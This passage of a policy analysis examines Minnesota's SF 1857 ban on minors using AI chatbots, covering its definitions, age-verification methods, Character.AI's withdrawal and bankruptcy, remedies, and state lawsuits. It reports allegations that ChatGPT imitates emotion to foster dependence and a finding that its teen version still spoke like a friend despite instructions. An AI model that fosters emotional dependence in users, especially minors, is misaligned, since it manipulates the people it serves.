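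**ChatGPT** is probably not an AI companion, because OpenAI offers it as a tool for many tasks. Whether it is a chatbot under the bill depends on how a court would interpret ordinary friendliness. Taken literally, "I'd love to help" expresses a desire, and "I'm sorry you had a bad day" expresses an emotion. But people who hear a recorded apology for a delay don't think the recording feels sorry, and most adults would likely treat ChatGPT's polite phrases the same way. This argument is weaker when a teenager confides in ChatGPT for months and the replies become warmer and more personal.

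OpenAI would have some control over whether the ban covers its chatbot. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, points out that developers can instruct a model to use first-person pronouns, imitate empathy or tell jokes, so they can also instruct it not to. The group wants Congress to require an impersonal default setting for minors that keeps the chatbot useful for information. Under SF 1857, OpenAI could try such a setting or exclude minors. The bill doesn't establish how much warmth would bring a chatbot under the ban, so a cautious company might exclude minors.

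**A school tutor** would probably have been allowed under the 2025 text, because homework isn't recreation. The second engrossment has no exemption for education. A tutor that only marks errors and explains them would fall outside the definition, but one that writes "I'm so proud of you!" after a correct answer expresses an emotion, so it might count as a chatbot. That phrase alone would not make it an AI companion, because praise counts there only if it seems excessive and designed to foster attachment, but the ban applies to either kind of product. The school might share the responsibility, because the ban covers anyone who "distributes" a chatbot and does not exempt schools.

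**A shop's service bot** raises much the same question, with less at stake for the child. A bot that only looks up orders and reports where parcels are does not convey humanity. But many businesses give their bots a human first name and have them apologize for late deliveries, and a generative bot that does this could arguably convey humanity. If so, the shop would have to keep minors from using it, even to ask about a pair of shoes. Many other bills avoid this result by exempting customer service bots, research assistants or workplace tools, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Those exemptions can create other problems, since a bot that starts out answering questions about returns may go on to chat about anything. Still, SF 1857 could exempt bots that stick to the company's own products.

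**Game characters** with scripted lines no longer count as chatbots under the amendments. A character that uses generative AI might say that it wants revenge for its brother's death. For the ban to apply on that basis, the chatbot must convey that "it" has the desire, and the game's maker would argue that the desire belongs to an invented person. Character.AI could make the same argument, so a court that accepted it for games might find it hard to reject for companion chatbots. The Idaho Legislature's *Senate Amendment to S.B. No. 1297* (2026) exempts a game's chatbot only if its replies stay on the game and avoid mental health, self-harm and material harmful to minors. Minnesota's bill has no such exemption.

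A talking toy that runs on generative AI and tells a child "I love you" fits both definitions. Common Sense Media, which reviews media and technology for families, describes AI toys as deliberately designed to form emotional bonds with young children. The first engrossment would clearly have covered such a toy. The second may not, because the toy is also a consumer electronic device with a speaker that responds to voice commands, and such a device is exempt if it "acts as" a virtual assistant. In ordinary usage, an assistant does things like set alarms and answer questions, so a toy bear that mostly chats and tells stories would not be one. But a manufacturer could add a timer and a weather report and then claim the exemption. The exemption was probably meant for phones and smart speakers, but the bill does not require an exempt device to avoid emotional bonds, so it could also cover toys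 for the youngest children.

A phone's built-in assistant is the clearest example of an exempt chatbot. The phone has a speaker and interfaces for voice and text, and the assistant responds to either. It would remain exempt even if it ran on generative AI and spoke as warmly as a companion chatbot. The limits of the exemption are harder to determine because it applies to a device, while a chatbot is usually software that people can reach from several devices. If the same assistant also had a website, the ban might cover a teenager using it on a school computer but would not cover a friend using it on a phone.

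Separate apps are a bigger problem. A phone running ChatGPT also answers questions by voice and text, so it is arguably acting as a virtual assistant. A court would have good reason to reject that argument, because it would exempt nearly every chatbot that minors use on their phones. The argument would be stronger if a user could make ChatGPT the phone's default assistant, or if the phone's own assistant passed questions on to another company's model. Limiting the exemption to software supplied by the device's manufacturer would exclude separate apps, but it would still exempt a built-in assistant that behaves like a companion.

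### Google and exemptions in other states

Other states have considered exempting different products. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook*, published in March 2026, compares chatbot bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska. These bills regulate chatbots instead of banning minors from them. They typically require companies to remind users that the chatbot isn't human and to prevent output that encourages suicidal thoughts, with extra rules for minors. All six closely resemble a law that Oregon had just passed, but all except Georgia's add an exemption for chatbots inside another service. Transformer notes that this exemption could free companies such as Meta and Google from the rules.

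Google publicly supported the bills in Arizona, Hawaii and Nebraska, and its representative suggested changes to Hawaii's text at a hearing on March 18. The similar exemptions suggest that someone coordinated the bills, but do not prove that Google wrote them. Neither Google nor the sponsors answered Transformer's questions about Google's role. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, had not seen a model bill but said Google had been "consistent on what they want to see." Marjorie Connolly of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the large technology companies, said lobbyists commonly supply whole bills and then use other groups to make the support look local.

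Some of the bills also limit which users count as minors. Arizona's rules for minors apply only to account holders, so they would not cover a child who uses a free chatbot without signing up. Hawaii's apply only when a company has "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" that the user is a minor. Safety advocates see a loophole in these conditions. Bagchi argued that even Hawaii's standard could push companies into checking ages or collecting more data on users. SF 1857 has no comparable condition, so a company must keep minors out regardless of what it knows about a user.

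Transformer does not include Minnesota among the six states or connect Google with SF 1857. Minnesota's exemption also covers a type of device, not chatbots inside other services. If Meta put a companion character inside a messaging app, the other states' bills might exempt it, but under SF 1857 it would face the same test as a character on a separate website.

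## How companies would keep minors out

SF 1857's main requirement is that a company "must ensure" minors have no access. The Minnesota Legislature's second engrossment of the bill does not specify a method of age assurance, the term for any way of finding out whether a user is old enough. The bill would not excuse a company because it didn't know a user was 15 or because it had a parent's permission.

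The 2025 text was more specific. In the Minnesota Legislature's copy, its proof-of-age clause required a company to check each person before giving them access. Adults would have had to prove their age too, because a company can't tell who is a minor without checking everyone. The clause did not define proof, but the sponsors probably had documents or something similar in mind, since a typed date of birth is only a statement. In February, AVPA (2026), the trade association for age-verification companies, listed SF 1857 as a bill that would require age verification. At that point, no state made everyone prove their age before using AI. The few state laws on AI companions generally applied their protections for minors only when a company had "actual knowledge" that a user was a minor.

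The amendments that removed this clause in March also changed the main duty. The 2025 text made it unlawful to "allow" a minor to use a chatbot, while the Minnesota Legislature's first engrossment introduced the words "must ensure." Companies could now choose their own method but would be responsible for the result.

Suppose a 16-year-old gets past an age check with her sister's driver's license. Under a law based on actual knowledge, the company would not be liable until it learned her age. If the law required reasonable efforts, a court would decide whether the check was good enough. SF 1857 has neither limit, so the company has arguably broken the law simply because she got in. It could reply that it never made the chatbot "available" to her because she deceived it, and a judge might accept that if the check was strong. But the company would have to build its system without knowing whether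 a court would agree. The South Dakota Legislature's bill at least defines age verification as confirming that a user is 18 by authenticating a document such as a driver's license or passport.

### The wind-down before January 15, 2027

The duty to wind down service for minors would have taken effect the day after the bill became law, before the ban itself. If Governor Walz had signed the ban with the rest of the commerce bill on May 27, companies would have had about seven and a half months to "begin decreasing services in a manner that does not harm minors" and then end them.

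The bill does not set a first step or a pace, and it does not define harm. A daily time limit that shrinks to nothing would probably count as decreasing services. The pace is harder to decide, because a quick cut could distress a child who talks to the same character every night, while a slow one prolongs the use that the ban is meant to end. It is also unclear who could enforce the transition rule, because the bill's remedies apply to violations of "this section," meaning the ban, and the transition rule is in a separate section.

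A company cannot reduce service to minors until it knows which accounts belong to them, so in practice age checks would have had to begin in 2026, well before the ban took effect.

### Five ways to check age

The cheapest check is to ask for the user's date of birth. This requires little personal information, but a child can get past it by entering an earlier year. It still identifies minors who answer honestly, and companies often combine it with other checks. On its own, it would be a weak way to meet a duty to "ensure" that minors are kept out.

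Checking an identity document is the most exact method because the document shows the user's date of birth, so the check can exclude even someone who turns 18 tomorrow. OpenAI uses an outside company, Persona, for these checks. The user photographs a license, passport or similar document, and Persona reads the date of birth and compares the photo on the document with a live selfie. According to OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, users may cover the document's number but not their name, birth date or photo. Persona deletes the images within seven days and gives OpenAI a date of birth or an age estimate, but not the document. The chat service Discord also uses outside vendors, which it says return only an age signal and cannot connect a user's information to a Discord account.

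This arrangement reduces the privacy risk but doesn't remove it, since the user must trust the vendor to delete the images. Document checks can also let in a teenager who borrows a document and keep out an adult who has no valid one or refuses to upload it to talk to a chatbot.

Some people who object to showing identity documents may be willing to take a selfie instead. In face-based age estimation, software finds the face in the picture and converts it into numbers. A model trained on faces of people of known age then estimates the person's age, without needing to know who they are. The picture does not always have to leave the phone. Discord, for example, works only with vendors that make the estimate entirely on the user's device.

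The best public evidence on accuracy comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that runs a continuing test of age-estimation algorithms submitted by developers. The most accurate algorithm in its 2014 study had an average error of 4.3 years, according to NIST. By 2024, an algorithm from the company ROC had an average error of 2.3 years for people aged 18 to 24, though Biometric Update's *ROC set new highs in NIST biometrics testing for age estimation* notes that the photos were police mugshots. Selfies that teenagers take in poor light may be harder to judge.

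An average error of 2.3 years is good for guessing someone's age but poor for deciding whether they are at least 18. If the errors follow a bell curve and are as likely to be too high as too low, software that admits everyone it estimates at 18 or over would let in about 43% of people aged 17 and a half. It would also turn away about 24% of people who had just turned 20.

Raising the cutoff lets fewer minors through but makes more adults prove their age some other way. "Challenge 25" is named after the practice of shops asking for identification from anyone who looks under 25. In software, it lets people pass on their face alone only if their estimated age is at least 25. On the same assumptions, fewer than 1% of those aged 17 and a half would get through, but about 96% of the 20-year-olds would need another proof of age.

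NIST's measurements are less favorable than this simple model. In the results of May 15, 2026, the lowest false-positive rate for Challenge 25 was 0.017, with a margin of 0.010, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. Even the best product, from the German company Dermalog, therefore passed roughly one or two in every 100 people who were too young. A different product, Entrust's Onfido, wrongly failed 6.0% of females and 12.8% of males who were old enough, which were the lowest and second-lowest false-negative rates NIST had recorded. No single product necessarily achieves both results, and the rates depend heavily on the ages of the people tested. A 19-year-old should fail Challenge 25 if the software works properly. The results also vary by sex and region of origin, although the gaps are narrowing among the newest algorithms.

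### Predicting age from behavior

The fourth method estimates whether a user is a minor from how they use their account, without requiring a document or picture. OpenAI began applying this to ChatGPT's consumer accounts in January 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the signals as the age of the account, the hours when the user is active, usage patterns over time and the user's stated age. The company's later help page adds the general topics of conversation. A model combines these into an estimate, which can change as more information comes in. When OpenAI is unsure, it applies the teen settings, which an adult can remove by sending Persona a selfie or a document.

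The company infers users' ages from ordinary use, so what they give up is less visible to them than when they submit a document. People who dislike this can avoid it only by verifying their age, which means giving Persona a picture. Soon after the launch, TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* described adults who ended up in teen mode and resented having to hand over more personal details to get out.

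OpenAI concedes that its predictions are not perfect but gives no error rate in its two public explanations. The best-known figure comes from a Wall Street Journal report, which Sherwood News summarizes as saying that the system mistook minors for adults about 12% of the time. The Decoder compares this with roughly 100 million underage users a week. If the rate held for all of them, about 12 million minors would have adult settings. The Journal's report was about OpenAI's plans for an adult mode and predates the company's current teen version, so the rate may have changed.

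In an October 2026 test for the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026), testers registered accounts as adults and used them over many days. None of the accounts switched to the teen version, even after the testers said they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. The institute, which belongs to Common Sense Media, takes money from philanthropy and the industry. It does not give the number of accounts tested, so no error rate can be calculated. But the result suggests that a false birth date at registration can defeat the age prediction meant to catch it.

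The main legal difficulty with predicting age from behavior is that a new account has no behavior to analyze, and better accuracy would not solve this. By the time a company has enough evidence to identify a 14-year-old, the 14-year-old has already been using the chatbot, which SF 1857 would prohibit. The company would have to treat every new user as a minor until it had reason to think otherwise.

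OpenAI might be able to keep serving minors under the ban because it has a teen version of ChatGPT. *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) describes this version, which began rolling out on August 18, 2026. Users get it if they give an age from 13 to 17 or if the system predicts they are under 18. OpenAI instructs the model not to call itself a friend or suggest that it has feelings or is sentient. Those are close to the traits that make a product a chatbot under SF 1857, so OpenAI could argue that minors may use this version. That argument depends on how well the model follows its instructions, and the Youth AI Safety Institute found that it still talked like a friend when teenagers treated it as a person.

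### Age signals from phones and app stores

The last method moves the check from the chatbot to the device. The user or a parent enters the user's age once, when setting up a phone or an app store account, instead of giving it to every company. The operating system or store then passes an age signal to the apps. The chatbot company may learn only that the user falls in a certain age group.

Several states have started to require this. Inside Privacy (2026) divides their laws into two groups. Texas, Utah, Louisiana and Alabama regulate app stores and require a parent's consent before a minor downloads or buys an app. California, Colorado and Illinois regulate operating systems and ask parents only to provide an age. Minnesota is in neither group, and a parent's approval in an app store would not make a download lawful under SF 1857.

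Many of these systems would have arrived too late for a ban that began in January 2027. Texas's law is in effect while a court challenge continues, and Alabama's takes effect on January 1, 2027. But Utah's and Louisiana's amended laws take effect in May and July 2027, and Colorado's in July 2028, with six more months for devices already set up. The signal can also be wrong. A parent may register a tablet in their own name and give it to a child, or a child may use an older sibling's phone. A signal designed for apps may not help with a chatbot opened in a web browser.

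| Method | What the user gives up | How it commonly fails |
|---|---|---|
| Self-declared age | A date of birth, true or false | Children lie |
| Identity document | Name, birth date, photo and often a selfie | Borrowed documents; adults without one or unwilling to upload it |
| Face-based estimate | A selfie, which may stay on the device | Large errors near age 18 |
| Prediction from behavior | Analysis of topics and habits | New accounts; minors who registered as adults |
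| Device or app store signal | An age or age group, given at setup | Shared devices; wrong age at setup; web browsers |

### A service with a million users

An error rate that sounds low can still affect many people, and most of a chatbot's users are usually adults. A hypothetical service might have 1,000,000 users, of whom 100,000 are minors. If its age check catches 95% of the minors and wrongly blocks 5% of the adults, it misses 5,000 minors and blocks 45,000 adults.

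| | Blocked | Let in | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minors | 95,000 | 5,000 | 100,000 |
| Adults | 45,000 | 855,000 | 900,000 |
| All users | 140,000 | 860,000 | 1,000,000 |

The check lets in 5,000 minors and blocks 45,000 adults, who make up 32% of everyone it blocks. Its error rate is 5% for both groups, but there are nine times as many adults, so it makes nine times as many mistakes with them.

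The assumed share of minors is realistic for a companion service, since about a tenth of Character.AI's users were under 18. The assumed accuracy may be too high. OpenAI's system reportedly missed 12% of minors, and at that rate 12,000 minors would get in.

The company could make the check stricter. If a higher cutoff caught 99% of minors but blocked 15% of adults, only 1,000 minors would get in, while the number of blocked adults would triple to 135,000, more than half of all the people blocked. Most of those adults could presumably get back in by uploading an identity document. Those who lack a document or don't want to send one would stay out.

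SF 1857 gives companies a strong reason to choose the stricter age check. Letting in a minor could lead to a lawsuit or a civil penalty, while a company that blocked an adult would lose a customer but face no claim from that adult under the bill. Because companies must "ensure" that minors are kept out, even a good check leaves some legal risk, and tightening it reduces that risk but makes access harder for adults. A company would probably start with a face-based age estimate or an age prediction, then ask for a document from anyone who was not clearly an adult.

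NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, made a similar argument against another Minnesota chatbot bill, SF 4997. That bill would have required "good faith" efforts to find out whether users were minors, with strict liability for failure. NetChoice predicted that this would push companies toward age verification or estimation systems, which often depend on identity documents or biometric data. Its members have an interest in avoiding the expense, but the reasoning is sound and applies more strongly to SF 1857, which doesn't mention good faith.

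The pressure to check ages would have limits. The attorney general could decline to sue a company with a careful system, and a court could set a penalty far below the maximum. A company could also avoid checking ages by giving every user in Minnesota an impersonal version of its chatbot, or by leaving the state. Companion services could not easily offer an impersonal version, because they sell the chatbot's personality.

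The bill also sets no rules for the information that stricter checks would collect. It doesn't require companies to delete the information or forbid them to use a customer's face or birth date for other purposes. OpenAI's seven-day limit and Discord's on-device rule are company policies, and SF 1857 would not have required competitors to adopt them.

### Character.AI's withdrawal from minors

More than a year before the ban's planned start, Character.AI decided to end minors' open-ended chats, meaning free conversations with its characters. It announced the decision on October 29, 2025, and set a deadline of November 25. The change affected about 10% of its 20 million users. Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*, reports that the company was facing several lawsuits over young users and a federal inquiry that covered seven companies.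 Character.AI cited news reports and questions from regulators. Its statement, which SiliconANGLE (2025) quotes, included the question of how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly." That concern is close to the argument for a ban over a milder rule.

Character.AI phased out the chats over four weeks. Minors could at first talk to characters for two hours a day, and the company planned to lower the limit before the final date. EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push* reports that minors could still generate images and read their old conversations after the chats ended. The company also promised ways to make videos and stories with its characters. SF 1857 might have allowed these features, depending on how much they resembled conversation.

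Character.AI combined several of the methods above to identify minors. In the first weeks, it judged age partly by the type of character a user chose. The full system began with account data, according to PiunikaWeb (2025), and users it judged to be adults didn't have to do anything. PiunikaWeb, citing a statement by a Character.AI employee, reported that anyone flagged as a possible minor went straight to the restricted version. A user who disagreed could send a selfie, and if the resulting age estimate was inconclusive, Persona asked for a government document. Character.AI said it never saw those documents.

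The checks did not reach everyone on November 25, the date from which eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, said users under 18 could no longer have open-ended chats. In the discussions that PiunikaWeb followed, people in Brazil, New Zealand and Canada reported that the app worked as before. Some adults in the United States never saw a check either, though those with a long account history might not expect one. A company with a duty to "ensure" that no minor has access could not phase in its checks this way after the duty took effect.

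Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several families suing Character.AI, called the decision a "good first step" in a statement to Fortune. She also said the company had not explained how it would verify ages or protect privacy, or dealt with the psychological effect of suddenly cutting off young people who had become emotionally dependent. Minnesota's transition rule addresses the last concern and would have allowed far more time than Character.AI's four weeks.

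What happened to those young people is mostly unknown. Jones, in *Teens are upset that they can't speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore*, cites a Wall Street Journal article on the anguish of some young "power users" as their access began to run out. The reports don't establish how many teenagers were upset or for how long, how many minors the checks missed, or whether those who lost access moved to another chatbot. Engadget's *Meta is temporarily pulling teens' access from its AI chatbot characters* reports that Meta, a large competitor, later paused teenagers' access to its own AI characters worldwide.

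Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, less than a year after excluding minors. Its notice to users, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds." *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company spent heavily on running its product and earned little from it, which suggests that excluding minors did not ruin the business. Legal costs contributed, but the company said the business was unsustainable even without them.

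The bankruptcy then raised a privacy problem that SF 1857 does not address. Nearly a year after minors lost open-ended chat, Character.AI still held their conversations. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports that the company put more than 21 million US accounts up for sale, 2.1 million registered to minors. The data included private chats, internet addresses, location-related information and internal risk scores for users it had flagged. In some of the chats, children had told "therapist" characters about self-harm and suicidal thoughts.

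Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to Character.AI's proposed sale of users' personal information. *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella, 2026) lists Minnesota among them. They argued that state law barred the sale, especially of chats from when users were minors, and California's Rob Bonta said the company had promised never to sell the information. The first bidder was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, formed one day before Character.AI selected it. Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer secret until the judge made disclosure a condition of going ahead. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026) identifies the backer as Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

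Smirks and Pangs won the auction for Character.ai with a bid of more than $32 million, up from an opening offer of $10 million, and Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a license and some other assets. The company's December 2 announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), describes the buyer as a new operator for the service, not a data broker. Adults' accounts and chat histories will move to the buyer, but those of users under 18 will not. The sale still needs court approval, and a hearing is set for December 7 and 8.

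Excluding minors' data depends on the same age checks as the chat ban did. Character.AI can hold back the accounts it knows or believes belong to minors, but if a 15-year-old registered as an adult and the age checks didn't catch it, that account would probably go to the new owner with every conversation in it.

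## Who could sue and what a violation would cost

Under SF 1857, both an injured individual and the attorney general could sue a company that let a minor use a chatbot. The sponsors rewrote most of the bill between 2025 and 2026, but the second engrossment keeps the original remedies word for word.

### What an injured individual could claim

An injured person could ask for damages, statutory damages, a court order, and legal costs, including reasonable attorney fees. Damages compensate for a loss that the plaintiff proves, such as the cost of treatment, and SF 1857 sets no limit on them. The $1,000 maximum applies only to statutory damages, which a court may award without proof of the size of the loss.

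Short summaries can blur this difference. track.mn's *SF1886*, a summary of the AI disclosure bill, which has the same remedies, describes the damages as "up to $1,000," wrongly suggesting that a family with large hospital bills could recover no more than that. Press accounts that merge the two kinds of lawsuit can lead readers to think a family could sue for $5 million. Only the attorney general could seek that penalty, and it would go to the state.

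Recovering attorney fees may matter more to many plaintiffs than the $1,000, which would pay for only a few hours of a lawyer's time. *Minnesota Private Attorney General Statute*, a law firm's guide, cites a state Supreme Court case for the point that plaintiffs who had to pay their own lawyers would lose nearly all the money they won.

In other ways, SF 1857 is milder than two laws that Maye Quade sponsored in the Senate the same year. The social media law allows punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss to punish the company, for reckless or knowing violations, according to the Minnesota House of Representatives. Under the nudification law, a victim can claim punitive damages and up to three times the actual loss. SF 1857 allows neither punitive nor triple damages, but a plaintiff would not have to show that the company was reckless or knew a child was using its product.

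The bill does not define "injured." Self-harm that required treatment would clearly count if the chatbot caused it, and lost sleep or falling grades might. A teenager who chatted for a month without ill effect probably has no claim, because the word "injured" would add nothing if every violation were an injury. But a lawyer could argue that statutory damages exist for people who can't prove a loss, so access alone should be enough. It is also unclear when parents could sue on their own behalf, though a parent who paid for therapy would have a reasonable argument.

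### What section 8.31 allows

The attorney general's powers would come mostly from an existing law, section 8.31 of the Minnesota Statutes (*Additional Duties of Attorney General*, 2025), which covers unlawful business practices, including consumer fraud and false advertising.

The attorney general can investigate before suing. If the office has reasonable grounds to suspect a violation, it can send a company written questions, which the company must answer within 20 days. The office can also demand documents or sworn testimony on 15 days' notice, and a court can force a company to comply. In a chatbot case, the office could ask how many accounts the company's software had flagged as belonging to minors and what the company did about them.

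Many investigations could end in a settlement. Section 8.31 allows an "assurance of discontinuance," a company's written promise to stop a practice, which a court must approve. The promise is not an admission of guilt, but breaking it is contempt of court. These agreements could provide some of the guidance on age checks that SF 1857 lacks. If the attorney general accepted a face-based check with a cutoff of 25 from one company, others would have some idea of what the office considered adequate, though a judge in a private lawsuit would not have to agree.

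If the case went to court, a judge could order the company to stop a violation or to refrain from a threatened one. The judge could also award compensation to injured people and appoint an administrator to monitor the business or wind it up.

The usual maximum penalty under section 8.31 is $25,000. SF 1857 raises the maximum to $5 million, but only for a person who "owns or controls a website, application, software, or program." The ban also covers distributors, so a toy store that sold a talking bear but had no control over its software might face only the ordinary penalty. The bill does not specify whether the larger penalty would replace the $25,000 or be added to it. Another state law, *Remedies* in the Minnesota Statutes (2024), expressly makes its own $50,000 penalty "in addition to" those in section 8.31.

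Penalties would go into the state's general fund, whereas the nudification law sends them to victim services. Money that the attorney general won for injured people would go to them, or to a consumer restitution account if the state could not reasonably distribute it. The Judiciary committee discussed on March 16 whether settlement money should go to victim services or other accounts, according to Citizen Portal's *Committee weighs several AI bills* (2026), another AI-written summary. Members also suggested leaving the details of damages to the Commerce committee, but neither committee changed the remedies.

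### One harmed child and 10,000 with access

SF 1857 also doesn't say whether the $5 million maximum applies to a whole case, to each child or to each time a child used the chatbot. The wording slightly favors one maximum per case, since it refers to "a civil penalty" in "an action." The nudification law, which had the same Senate sponsor, sets its $500,000 maximum "for each unlawful access, download or use," so the sponsor had a clear model for multiplying a penalty. But the $25,000 limit in section 8.31 has no such phrase either, and a court would probably look at how judges had counted violations under it.

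Each injured person could presumably claim the $1,000, but the bill also does not specify whether someone who used a chatbot on 50 days could claim it once or 50 times.

If a 15-year-old needs $40,000 of treatment and a court finds that conversations with an illegally available chatbot caused the injury, the family could recover the $40,000 and attorney fees. They could also ask for up to $1,000 in statutory damages, though a judge might refuse if that would compensate them twice for the same loss. In a second case, a company gives 10,000 minors access, and nobody can show that any of them was harmed.

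| Case | Private lawsuits | Attorney general's penalty |
|---|---|---|
| One child with $40,000 in proven losses | $40,000, possibly up to $1,000 more, and attorney fees | Up to $5 million |
| 10,000 minors, if access alone is not an injury | Nothing | Up to $5 million if the maximum applies per case; up to $50 billion if it applies per child |
| 10,000 minors, if access alone is an injury | Up to $10 million if all of them sued and each claimed once, plus attorney fees | The same as in the row above |

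No judge is likely to impose $50 billion for access without proven harm, and the absurdity of that total is another reason to read the $5 million maximum as applying to a whole case. On that reading, however, the largest services would pay the least per child. The maximum would be $500 per minor for a service with 10,000 minors and $50 for one with 100,000. A $5 million penalty could ruin a small company, but a very large one might fear a court order more. A sentence in the bill defining a single violation would resolve most of this uncertainty.

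### Liability for harm instead of a ban

A company could violate SF 1857 even if no one was harmed. Another Minnesota proposal, HF 4452 in the House and SF 4997 in the Senate, would have left chatbots legal for minors but made companies pay when certain kinds of harm followed.

The Minnesota Legislature's *HF 4452* (2026) would have required companies to tell users of all chatbots that they were talking to AI, and to prevent the chatbots from giving medical, mental health or legal advice that requires a license. People harmed by a violation could have sued for damages without a fixed limit.

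The strictest rules applied to companion chatbots. Their operators would have had to make a good-faith effort, using existing technology, to stop the chatbots from encouraging self-harm and to detect users who expressed thoughts of it. An operator that found either problem would have had to block the user for at least 72 hours and display contact information for a suicide crisis organization. An operator that broke these rules would have been liable if its chatbot contributed to a user's self-harm. Even if the chatbot had not encouraged self-harm, the operator could have been liable if it knew that a user was expressing such thoughts and neither blocked the user nor showed the crisis contact.

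The age-check duty that NetChoice criticized also applied only to companion chatbots. If a company failed to make a good-faith effort and its chatbot at least partly caused a minor's self-harm, the company would have been strictly liable, so the family would not have had to prove any further fault.

The two bills treat the same events differently. If a 14-year-old got past a careful age check and came to no harm, the company would probably owe nothing under HF 4452, but would arguably have broken SF 1857. If a companion encouraged a 20-year-old to self-harm, HF 4452 could apply but SF 1857 could not. The weakness of HF 4452 is that a family can usually sue only after someone has been hurt, and must then prove the chatbot's part in the harm.

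HF 4452 also had drafting problems. It repeatedly refers to a "covered user" without defining the term, and it does not define self-harm, so it is unclear whether the bill would apply to an eating disorder, for example. The bill went to the House Commerce committee on March 18, and track.mn's *HF4452* shows no later action except an added author. The Minnesota Legislature's *SF 4997* (2026) lists an introduction on April 7 and another author two days later, but no committee report.

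### State lawsuits without a ban

Attorneys general in other states are already using existing laws against chatbot companies. Kentucky brought the first chatbot harm case by a state on January 8, 2026, against the maker of Character.AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). The suit includes claims under the state's data protection law over missing age gates, parental consent and identity checks, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Kentucky Attorney General Files Lawsuit Against Character AI*. These measures are close to what SF 1857 would require.

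Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1. The suit has ten counts, including negligence, defective design, failure to warn and fraudulent misrepresentation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*. Florida wants civil penalties and an order barring OpenAI from collecting certain data from children under 13 without parental consent, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026).

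Eight more states sued OpenAI separately on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They share lawyers, and large passages of their complaints are identical, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). They mainly claim that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe when it was harmful, especially to children. They also accuse the company of using children's data without proper consent or adequate steps to identify which users were children. The states cite ChatGPT's imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulates users into depending on ChatGPT. SF 1857 uses similar behavior to define a chatbot.

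The eight states want penalties, damages and changes to how ChatGPT works, and they accuse OpenAI of creating a public nuisance, as Novak Jones (2026) reports in *Eight US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users*. OpenAI replied that it already has protections for children and requires a parent's permission for users under 18. It also said teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, according to Levy (2026) in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*. That average could still include a small group of very heavy users, who are the most likely to appear in a lawsuit.

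California followed in November with a lawsuit accusing OpenAI of deceptive safety claims, according to AP's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). At least ten states are now suing OpenAI, along with dozens of private plaintiffs, including families suing over deaths.

Minnesota is not among the ten, and Attorney General Keith Ellison does not appear to have sued any chatbot company for harming users. In September, he joined other attorneys general in asking Congress for rules on AI development, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans* (2026). In October, before the states objected to the sale of Character.AI's user data, he joined a coalition of 40 attorneys general in a notice to the bankruptcy court. The office's *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers*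 (2026) describes the notice as a request for protections in any sale. New York and California are leading a multistate investigation of OpenAI that became public in June, but it is unclear whether Minnesota is part of it.

### What a ban would add

Ellison could already bring a case like Iowa's, since section 8.31 covers consumer fraud and false advertising. The privacy group EPIC writes in *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* that "No law has an AI exemption." Claims under existing law can also lead to large settlements. Levy reports that in August 2026, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement and new safety measures after nearly every state brought claims over children's use of social media.

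A ban would mainly make the case simpler to prove. To win on defective design, a plaintiff generally has to show what was wrong with the product, and the company can answer with its own experts and safety tests. A deception claim depends on whether what the company told the public was misleading. Under SF 1857, the attorney general would have to prove only that the product met the bill's definition, that the company operated or distributed it, and that minors could use it. Good safety features might persuade a judge to set a lower penalty, but they would not be a defense.

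A family would still have to prove an injury and its cause. It could argue that the harmful conversations would never have happened if the company had kept the child out, and it would not have to show that a better design would have prevented them. But the company could argue that the child was already ill or that something else caused the harm. Proving the cause of a suicide attempt or an eating disorder may be the hardest part of the case, and the ban would do little to make it easier.

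The advantage would also vary by product. Character.AI clearly meets the definition, so a case against a similar service could be short. With ChatGPT, the two sides might argue for as long over whether its friendly phrases convey emotions as they would have over its design. Existing law would still govern harm to adults and anything that happened before January 15, 2027.

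## Evidence that chatbots harm minors

A family suing under SF 1857 would have to prove that a chatbot injured a particular child. The sponsors make a broader argument for the ban, that chatbots hurt children often and badly enough to justify barring all minors from using them. Some of what they and their supporters said goes beyond what the public record supports.

In her best-known sentence, as FOX 9 quotes it, Maye Quade listed three ages (14, 11 and 9) and three outcomes (suicide, eating disorders and self-harm) without specifying which outcome went with which age. She may have meant that nine-year-olds are dying by suicide, or only that a nine-year-old has suffered one of the three outcomes. Parents have alleged in court that chatbots contributed to the suicides of children aged 13 and 14. The prominent lawsuits do not include a death at nine, though Maye Quade may know of cases that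 never became public.

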